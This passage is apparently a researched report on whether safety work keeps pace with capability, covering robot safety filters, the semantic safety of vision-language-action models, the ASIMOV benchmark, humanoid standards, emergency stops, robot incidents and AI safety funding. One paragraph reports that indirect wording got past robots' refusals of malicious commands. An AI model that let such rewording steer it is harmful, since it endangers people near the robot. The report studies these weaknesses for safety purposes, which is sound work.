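where a is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Third, at each instant the filter compares the planner's command with this condition. If the command satisfies it, the filter passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes the closest command that does.

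Suppose a is 1 per second, the person stands still, and the planner commands the robot to drive straight at them at 1 m/s. Distance then falls at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. At 3 metres the cap is 2.5 m/s, and the filter changes nothing. The filter begins to slow the robot at 1.5 metres. The cap falls to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre and to zero at half a metre. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.3 m/s, every cap drops by 0.3 m/s. At 0.6 metres the cap is then −0.2 m/s, so the robot must back away.

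The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² travels another 25 cm before it stops, so h has to include braking distance. Every state in the safe set must also have at least one permissible command. For example, a filter that relies on the robot backing away can't guarantee safety when there is a wall behind it.

Finding a set without such dead ends is the hard part. An arm with seven joints has 14 quantities to track, a position and a speed for each joint. Checking only ten values of each would mean checking 100 trillion combinations. Researchers have better methods than checking every combination, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* still describes safety for general complex systems as an open problem, despite a great amount of work in the last decade.

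Safety filters have received plenty of research attention. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) cites four overview articles on safe learning and safety filters. These filters are attractive for newer robots because they work regardless of how the planner arrived at its command. A filter set to keep a robot half a metre from people will do so even when the commands come from a neural network that nobody can interpret, provided that the sensors have located the people correctly.

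### When the danger is in the meaning

Learned robot control increasingly relies on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. One widely used collection holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The model learns to reproduce the demonstrator's next action. This training covers safety only implicitly, because the demonstrators mostly behaved safely, and the model may see few examples of what it should refuse to do.

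Small errors accumulate. If a robot performs each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. People may be able to correct a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but they have no such chance when a robot drops a pan of oil.

The larger change is in what counts as dangerous. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm may be identical whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on contact force would not prevent the burn, because the robot never touches the child.

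In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for problems such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They say that until recently robot safety research was mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Andrea Bajcsy made a similar point in an abstract for a 2025 ICRA workshop, writing that people commonly equate safety with collision avoidance although it can mean much more.

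In principle, a barrier function could handle the kettle. An engineer would define h so that it became negative whenever hot liquid was about to reach skin. But the robot would first have to recognise that the kettle is full, that the water is hot and that the small object beside the mug is a hand. The engineer would also need to have anticipated kettles, peanuts and everything else in a home. Work such as *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) tries to let people add constraints in their own words. This helps with hazards the engineer did not anticipate, but if a language model interprets those words to define the safe set, the filter is only as reliable as the interpretation. The mathematical guarantee covers only the final step of keeping the robot within the safe set it has been given.

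Barez nonetheless argues for protections that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Li and colleagues similarly say that in factories these models must work through certified safety mechanisms and not control the machine without restraint. This advice is sound for an arm swinging near someone's face, but it would not help in the peanut example, so the older research applies only partly to the new robots.

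Safety systems must also work quickly. Li and colleagues put the time available to a safety system in a self-driving car at under 100 milliseconds. A large model that needs longer to recognise a hazard may reach the right decision too late. A household robot has more time, but its owner will soon switch off a safety system that pauses to check every object the robot handles.

### Testing whether robots recognise harm

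The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, tests whether the models that direct robots can distinguish acceptable instructions from undesirable ones. Its image questions were made from video frames of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model proposed an edit to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the edit. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new image, with instructions that would lead to good, neutral or bad outcomes. Context matters because "grasp the chainsaw" may be acceptable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

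Other questions came from hospital injury reports. In one, a man slicing carrots forgets to use the guard on his slicer. A third group consists of dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. The test portion has 310 scenes or contexts and 2,273 instructions, with 1,140 human labels. The training portion has over 500,000 contexts and 2.9 million instructions, but no human labels.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers by placing a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language, before the question. They had a model write the rules from the same risky scenes and then amend them automatically when they proved too crude. Amending one such constitution raised agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with rules written by people or with no rules.

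Even the best combination disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. This is not an accident rate, because the benchmark deliberately collects cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and its labels record whether an instruction is desirable, which is a matter of preference as well as injury. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure may understate what current ones can do. It may also overstate the tested models' ability, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote many of the questions and answered some, and a model may more easily recognise the kinds of danger it generates. Sermanet and colleagues collected 59 further scenes by hand, partly because generated data could be biased.

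A bigger limitation is that most of the benchmark consists of questions and answers. Two other tests that Li and colleagues review show that recognising a hazard and acting on it are separate abilities. In SafeAgentBench, leading systems did not reliably reject even openly hazardous instructions, such as putting bread on a stove and turning it on. In AgentSafe, some systems noticed the hazard but failed to plan around it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests how well vision-language models detect unsafe actions in household scenes.

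Deliberate misuse is an even harder problem. Barez and his colleagues found that robots easily refused directly malicious commands, but that indirect wording got past those refusals without any hardware tampering. The article is an opinion piece and gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that the weakness exists but doesn't show how common it is. Li and colleagues reviewed research on attacks and defences and found that most known attacks have no principled countermeasure and that most evaluations take place only in simulation. A defence that works in simulation may fail under real lighting or with a worn gripper.

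However, one method in the same review, FailSafe, generates examples of failures paired with corrective actions, and training on them improved existing robot models. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites a training method that constrains a model's actions for safety while maintaining its general performance. Such methods are relevant to whether safety lags behind capability, because a developer has little reason to leave out a safeguard that doesn't reduce capability.

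Research on semantic safety lagged further behind capability than research on collisions did, and it had no counterpart to the crude 0.25 m/s speed limit of 2006. Li and colleagues treat RT-2, a Google system presented in 2023, as the turning point at which developers began adapting vision-language models to control robots directly. Sermanet and colleagues released what they describe as the first large-scale multimodal safety benchmark of its kind in March 2025, after other researchers had already bypassed the safeguards of commercial robots in use.

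### No count of robot safety papers

Nobody appears to have published a count of safety papers at the main robotics conferences (ICRA, IROS, RSS and CoRL) like the one for machine learning conferences. The closest available figures give either the number of safety papers or the total number of papers, but not both.

*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) reports that the number of new papers in the largest open-access repository of robotics research rose from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this 39-fold increase must come from researchers posting more of their papers openly. If the number of safety papers in the repository had grown tenfold over the same period, their share of the total would still have fallen by about three quarters.

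Reviews of safety research don't show what share of all robotics research addresses safety. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) draws on over 500 works and describes the safety of robots and other physically acting AI as "still in its infancy". But those works include research on AI systems without bodies, and the survey does not compare them with robotics research as a whole. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) searched systematically for papers from 2018 to 2025 on robots that learn tasks involving contact. It excluded papers that did not address safety, stability or constraints, so it can't show what share of research on such robots addresses any of these.

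*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) states that most of these models focus on capability and efficiency rather than safety. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) makes the broader claim that robotics research often ignores the safety of the tasks robots carry out. Both statements are researchers' impressions, and they come from papers that propose a safety method, which usually begin by describing a gap for the method to fill. Li and colleagues, whose survey also has an interest in showing a gap, say that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do, but that the spread of powerful open models has been shifting researchers' attention towards safety. Both observations can be true, since effort may be growing while the tests still trail the models.

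Counting the papers on robot safety would be cheap. For the sustainability study, a language model read the full text of nearly 50,000 papers, and the whole experiment cost about $250. Someone could have a model check the same papers for work on safety. A smaller first step would be to count conference keywords, such as those in the index that Humanoids 2025 (2025) published, though these depend on how authors label their work.

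Defining safety research would be harder than computing its share of papers. Planning a path around obstacles, for example, protects people but also allows a robot to cross a room. ICRA accepted 1,606 papers in 2025, so each percentage point would be about 16 papers, and whether obstacle avoidance counts as safety could alone change the share by many points. Estimates of the trend would be more reliable than estimates of the share itself. When the sustainability researchers compared four language models, the models used different cutoffs but produced similar patterns.

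No percentage for robotics can yet support or refute the claim that safety gets too little effort. The AI figures are no substitute, because much robot safety work appears in control engineering and biomechanics journals or in insurers' reports, and never reaches a machine learning conference. For example, the Mainz pain study began as a project for an accident insurer, and an international specification now draws on it.

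## Robot standards and case reports

Comparing the dates of safety standards with those of the robots they cover shows that, for humanoid robots, this kind of safety work comes after the product. Robots that balance on legs were already at work when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved work on their first safety standard in May 2025, and ISO aims to publish it around May 2028. Standards usually arrive late, however, and the harm this does depends on where people use the robots in the meantime.

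### How a robot standard comes about

A robot safety standard sets out the hazards of one kind of machine and what its maker must do about each. Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee writes the standard for balancing robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part, describes the process. The group writes a first draft, the committee reviews it and looks for consensus, and ISO's wider membership comments and votes before final approval and publication. Meetings last several days, and smaller groups write between them.

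Manufacturers usually know the most about a new machine, so they do much of the standards work. Tech Briefs (2025) names three leaders of the American delegation: two work for robot makers (Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics) and one works for the trade association A3. Novanta lists early knowledge of coming rules among the reasons to join, and says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but also companies that would rather not redesign their robots. The need for consensus slows the work but makes it harder for one company to write the rules around its own product.

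Standards are not laws, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told a conference in February 2026 that the market enforces them, because a manufacturer has little choice once a customer or regulator asks for certification. She added that countries can adopt an ISO standard as their own, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

Standards are more closely tied to law in the European Union. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the EU's 2006 machinery directive and 2023 machinery regulation as related to the revised ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. EU machinery law applies even to a machine that has no standard of its own, but the manufacturer, the buyer and the regulator then have no agreed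 definition of how safe it must be.

### Standards and products by date

| Rules | Scope | Main dates | Robots already in use | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots where the public has no access | Editions of 2006, 2011 and 2025 | Collaborative robots increasingly common by 2014 | 2025 edition current |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; in the revision, service robots | 2014; final draft in July 2025 | Humanoids on open sale by June 2026 | 2014 edition current, revision awaiting approval |
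| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Approved as a project in May 2025, due about May 2028 | Balancing robots at work when the project began | Committee draft |
| China's humanoid standard system | Components, whole robots, uses, safety and ethics | February 2026 | More than 330 Chinese models in 2025 | Framework released |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years to write and was the first major revision since 2011, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. It adds explicit requirements for functional safety, guidelines for collaborative robots, and cybersecurity measures. Collaborative robots were already spreading by 2014, about a decade before this guidance arrived, although contact limits were published in 2016. The part of the standard covering the robot itself does not apply to robots made before its publication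 (ISO, 2025).

ISO 13482 is the standard for robots that work among the public. A revision reached its final draft on 24 July 2025, according to ISS, but ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026, so the edition in force dates from 2014, nine years before Google's RT-2. The revision covers commercial as well as personal service robots and sets requirements based on the conditions under which a robot may touch someone.

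Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits a humanoid in a factory. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which the British trade association MTA published, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 excludes industrial workplaces, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. The proposal also says that such machines were already in use and that ISO had no standard for them, either published or in development.

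According to ISO, the new standard was a committee draft under consultation by June 2026, though some sources say it is already in force. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) mistakenly gives that as the publication date. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, on a 36-month schedule that Franklin called fast. DIN, the German standards institute, gives January 2026 as the start of the European version, long before the text will be final.

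Once published, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. If any standard covers a humanoid in a home, a shop or a stage show, it will be ISO 13482. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, says that existing robot standards do not account for dynamic balance and that extending the current requirements will not be enough.

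China has moved faster in publishing standards. On 28 February 2026, a committee of its industry ministry released what SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes as the country's first high-level standards framework for these robots. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics across the whole industrial lifecycle, according to the Henan government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The framework organises a family of standards, so its release does not mean that any robot has passed a test. More than 140 Chinese manufacturers had already released over 330 models in 2025, before the framework came out, according to ministry figures in Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов*.

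Late in 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed a mandatory ethics standard to fill what *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026) calls a gap in the country's mandatory rules. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots and could not encourage emotional dependence. China had made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to make over 100,000 that year. Even if output stays at 100,000 a year, China will have made about 240,000 humanoids between the start of 2026 and May 2028. If ISO exempts existing robots from its own new standard, as it did with ISO 10218, that standard will apply to none of them.

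### When switching off is dangerous

The simplest way to make a fixed robot arm safe is to cut the power to its motors, which engineers call Safe Torque Off. Brakes then hold the joints in place. Many faults, such as a broken wire or a failed power supply, also stop the arm, so engineers do not have to foresee every fault to protect people.

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors, sensors and software work. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper* likens humanoids to inverted pendulums, which fall over unless something keeps correcting them. The average humanoid on the market is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller. A rough idea of the danger comes from treating it as a rigid, uniform pole of length L that topples about its foot. The top of the pole reaches the ground at

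v = √(3 × g × L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For L = 1.63 m, that is about 7 m/s. If the pole is leaning by 5 degrees when the power fails, it lands about 1.2 seconds later, which leaves a bystander little time to move.

A real robot folds at the knees and usually lands more gently. But if its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall still releases about 450 joules. The light arm in the German crash tests, which had an effective mass of 4 kg, carried only 8 joules at 2 m/s. A person underneath a falling robot would not absorb all of its energy, but Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person. They also found that all but two makers cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic instead of soft padding.

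One alternative to cutting a robot's power immediately is a category 1 stop, which stops the robot first and cuts the power afterwards. When someone presses the emergency button on Digit, Agility's humanoid, its motors stay powered until it has come gently to a halt, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This works only if the robot can still control its balance, so it offers the least protection when the balance system has failed.

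Another method is damping, in which the joints resist movement but no longer follow commands. The emergency button on the RBQ, a four-legged robot, has this effect, and the robot may sink to the ground under its own weight (Rainbow Robotics, *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*). A four-legged robot can do this more easily than a two-legged one. For safety-related stops in general, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* says to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes. A safety filter that keeps a robot half a metre from people would therefore need a much wider margin for the RBQ.

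The AgiBot X2 still relies on removing torque to stop. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* recommends damping and then zero torque as the safer way to shut the robot down, but tells users who need an immediate stop to go straight to zero torque. Someone should hold the robot's rear handle or rest its back against a chair as it enters that mode. This is reasonable advice for a routine shutdown, but in an emergency it would mean walking up to a robot that is out of control.

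Suppliers have proposed more graded responses. Synapticon's design has three tiers, and the first builds movement limits into the hardware for more than 50 joints and other moving axes. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for robots that assess the situation and then slow down, take another route or pause, rather than stopping fully by default. Such a robot would fall less often, but its safety would depend on assessing the situation correctly, whereas a button that cuts the power to a fixed arm works regardless of the arm's software.

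Little is known about how well any of this works. Rainbow's one metre is an instruction to users, not a measured average. Prather and Keller call stability the critical bottleneck, the area where performance measures and safety validation are most urgently needed. A useful test would record how far each robot travels after someone presses the button, how often it falls, how hard it lands, and whether the stop still works with a broken sensor. Until the industry agrees on such a test, a buyer cannot properly compare Digit's stop with the others. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by mounting a humanoid upper body on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, but such a robot generally cannot climb stairs.

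### Is a late standard a sign of neglect?

Standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market before writing a standard for it, as Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International told ANSI (2024). Waiting makes sense because a committee needs to know how machines fail and which protections work, and much of that knowledge comes from using the machines. Rules written too early may be needlessly strict, as the 2006 limits in ISO 10218 were for blunt impacts.

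Existing rules also cover some humanoids while a standard is missing. Prather and Keller describe the safety rules for industrial robots in guarded cells as mature and well defined. A fence protects people from a falling robot as well as from a swinging arm, so a factory can put a humanoid inside one and rely on decades of practice. Agility took a similar approach at the Automate trade fair in 2025, where Digit moved boxes in a confined area of the company's booth. In such cases, the delay mainly hurts the manufacturer. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said at the fair that the industry would be stuck until humanoids could leave the work cell.

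This defence works for factories, but not for living rooms and street shows, where robots aren't fenced off. In June 2024, when IEEE gave his study group a year to produce its recommendations, Prather thought that humanoids were developing too fast for the usual wait. If ISO keeps to its schedule, the new standard will take less than half as long as the last revision of ISO 10218. But with over 100,000 humanoids expected from China in 2026 alone, even a short delay can leave many robots without a standard.

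Some manufacturers protect people before a standard exists. Digit had its category 1 stop when Working Group 12 was still years from finishing its work. The date of a standard therefore shows when the industry agreed on what counts as safe, which may be well after the better companies started working on safety. Little can be inferred from it about the other companies. Kolhar, who tests robots at Figure AI but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that anyone can buy a humanoid with no safety certification for $14,000.

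### Complaints from inside the industry

Wise went further at the same event. "We are silent with regards to safety," she said, according to Tech Briefs, adding that the industry lacked even the basic red stop button. She also said that no humanoid was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people while each works on different objects. Wheeled warehouse robots do this by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too close. Wise argued that a humanoid cannot rely on the same method because its value lies in touching things.

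Executives rarely criticise their own industry like this, which gives her remarks some weight. But Agility also stood to gain from stricter rules. Digit has a stop button, according to heise, so her complaint about buttons cannot have applied to every robot, and an Agility employee leads the project to write the new standard. Her claim that existing standards do not cover humanoids is better supported, since the ISO proposal makes much the same point about industrial robots that balance.

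The other well-known complaint is a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel also says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He alleges that, in the same month it closed a funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors.

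Figure replies that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations are false, and that it will discredit them in court. A complaint is one side's account and cannot establish what happened. The claim about skulls is not very remarkable, since even the light arm in the German tests could break a trapped jaw, and factories have used far stronger robots for decades. The more important allegation is that Figure weakened its plan for protecting people from that force. If this is true, the company had begun safety work before its robots reached the market and then cut it back, so the problem was one of priorities as well as timing. Thubron reports that Figure expects to have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. ISO 25785-1 will not apply to those in homes.

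### Incidents in 2026

In June 2026 a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a public show in Xinjiang, China, kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) says that the robot was presumably a Unitree G1 and that, according to local media, the child was not seriously hurt. The article concludes that organisers should keep spectators at a proper distance. A rope around the stage would have done this, so preventing the kick would have required no new research.

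Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes two more cases. In the first, which Reuters reported in September 2026, a humanoid kicked its developer during a demonstration in China and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. If the remote was also his means of stopping the robot, as the controller is on the AgiBot X2, he lost it with the first kick. In the second case, a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made what looked like kicks until staff stepped in. The robot may have been following its programming, reacting to the touch or obeying a remote operator, and the video does not show which. The cause matters for prevention, because better contact sensing would do little to stop an operator who decides to make the robot kick.

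Such cases show that an accident can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often accidents happen, because nobody knows how many hours humanoids spend near people or how many incidents go unreported. Suppose each of the 40,000 humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026 had spent 100 hours near people, a total of 4 million hours. Three incidents would then be 0.75 per million hours. If the press had reported only one incident in a hundred, the true rate would be 75 per million hours. Reports may also become more frequent because there are more robots and more people filming them, even if each robot is getting safer.

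Incident databases built from news reports have the same weakness. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for the Figure lawsuit, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), although the event it records is a legal claim. A dropped load that bruised a warehouse worker might never make the news, so it would not enter the database.

China may be the first country able to calculate how many injuries humanoid robots cause per hour of use. In June 2026, the industry ministry's standards committee led the launch of a platform that can give each humanoid a unique identity from manufacture to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). If operators also had to record hours of use and injuries under that identity, regulators could compare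 models and see whether newer robots hurt people less often.

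## Counting money and people

Funding for AI safety is growing faster than spending on data centres, but from a base several hundred times smaller. Philanthropists gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, and their plans suggest about $1.8 billion for 2026. Four technology companies alone planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres. That is about 400 times the philanthropic funding suggested for that year, but it isn't the ratio of capability research to safety research, because data centres are used mostly for work other than research.

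### What philanthropists give

Much of the early money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all spending on AI safety came to about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the movement spent about $40 million on it in 2019. The 2025 total is about fourteen times the 2019 figure. The estimates cover different donors, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the difference in coverage does not explain all of the growth.

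The table shows what funders' grant lists and announcements suggested in August 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | Forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | Guess at one part of a $1 billion plan |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
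| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| Five smaller funds | $19m | $30m | Plans and estimates |
| Total | $554m | $1,780m | |

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its $400 million for 2025 covers only public grants from two of its funds, so the true figure may be higher. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million a year. This estimate is too high if a few very large gifts happened to fall in those six months.

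The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Any estimate of how much will go to AI safety is a guess. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and to work on democracy, and its $100 million may include grants for both. If Coefficient gave the same amount as in 2025, the total for 2026 would be about $1.2 billion, still double the 2025 total.

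Some of the money appears twice in the table. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through the platform Manifund. But leaving out all five smaller funds would lower the 2025 total by only 3% and the 2026 total by 2%.

Timing matters more, because a grant counts in full in the year a funder awards it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley to cover five years. When grants jump, the money therefore reaches researchers more slowly than the table suggests.

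The totals also include much more than research. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI says it will use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team, support more than 20 fellows a year and run more workshops. Other grants in the philanthropic total pay for policy work, advocacy or research on the welfare of AI systems. No funder's headline figure separates these from safety research.

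### What governments give

Britain has the largest government institute for testing advanced AI, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to maintain its current work. Mint's *AI oversight*, which calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind, gives figures of £240 million from the government and about £66 million for the annual budget. The £240 million is the total for the four years at £60 million, not extra money on top of the annual budget.

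HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI but didn't specify the period it covers. If the government spreads it over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the whole AI package came to more than £700 million, including more than £415 million for "AI security". That is 59% of the package, but it includes funding for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a scheme that will use it to strengthen cyber defences. AISI's £120 million, the part closest to safety research, is about 17% of the package.

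AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute) reports that the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. The low success rate shows that researchers want the money, but it doesn't show how many rejected projects were worth funding.

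When the project began, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced" challenges of the time, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

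The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. At about $1.30 to the pound, even AISI's lower budget of £60 million is nearly eight times CAISI's funding.

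A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The request would also cut NIST's total funding from $1,184 million, excluding projects that Congress added, to $854 million, so CAISI's share would rise from about 1% to 3%. Not all of the extra money would pay for safety research, because its purposes include spreading American AI abroad as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats.

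The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme for university researchers called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, when it was spending about $1 billion a year on computer science. Part of the programme's funding was private, because Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. NSF's listing for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is now marked as archived.

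The AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI together cost about $90 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. This comparison excludes some in-kind public support, such as AISI's priority access to computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

### Where 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 come from

People who think safety is underfunded often say that capability gets 100 or even 10,000 times as much money. Real figures can produce ratios from less than 10 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1.

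| Safety money | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022, $73m | Four companies' planned capital spending in 2026, $725bn | 10,000 to 1 |
| Philanthropy in 2025, $0.55bn | The same companies' capital spending in 2025, $410bn | 750 to 1 |
| Philanthropy expected in 2026, $1.8bn | The same companies' planned capital spending in 2026, $725bn | 400 to 1 |
| AISI, £240m over four years | UK research councils' AI funding, £1.6bn over four years | 7 to 1 |
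| CAISI in fiscal 2026, $10m | The rest of NIST's AI research, $45m | 4.5 to 1 |

The capital spending figures cover Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and come from the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

The ratio of 10,000 to 1 compares one funder's grants in 2022 with four companies' building plans in 2026. For that ratio to hold within 2026, total spending on safety would have to be $72.5 million, which is less than AISI's budget alone. When both amounts come from the same year, the ratio falls from about 750 to 1 in 2025 to 400 to 1 in 2026, assuming that donors and companies keep to their plans. The difference between the two amounts grows from about $410 billion to $723 billion. The conference papers show the same pattern of a falling ratio and a growing difference.

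Even 400 to 1 overstates the imbalance in research. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and companies use them to answer customers' requests, host other firms' software and choose advertisements, as well as to run experiments. If the equipment lasts five years and research takes up 10% of it (both invented figures), the $725 billion supplies $14.5 billion of research computing a year, about 8 times the philanthropic total. If research takes up half, the ratio is 40 to 1. Adding older data centres and capability researchers' pay would raise these ratios, and adding the companies' own safety work would lower them.

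Data-centre spending is better evidence about the problems safety researchers will face. More computing power lets companies train larger models and run more copies of them. But a safety method that works on one copy usually works on the others, so the need for safety research doesn't grow in proportion to the spending.

Research budgets are a fairer comparison, but the available ones cover only public money. The £1.6 billion is what UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds most public research in Britain, has committed directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront*. Some of it may pay for safety research, since UKRI supports the Alignment Project. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* shows AISI receiving 12% of the £2 billion for Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the United States, CAISI receives $10 million of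 NIST's $55 million budget for AI research and measurement, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). These low ratios are weak evidence about the whole field, because private companies do most of the work on frontier models.

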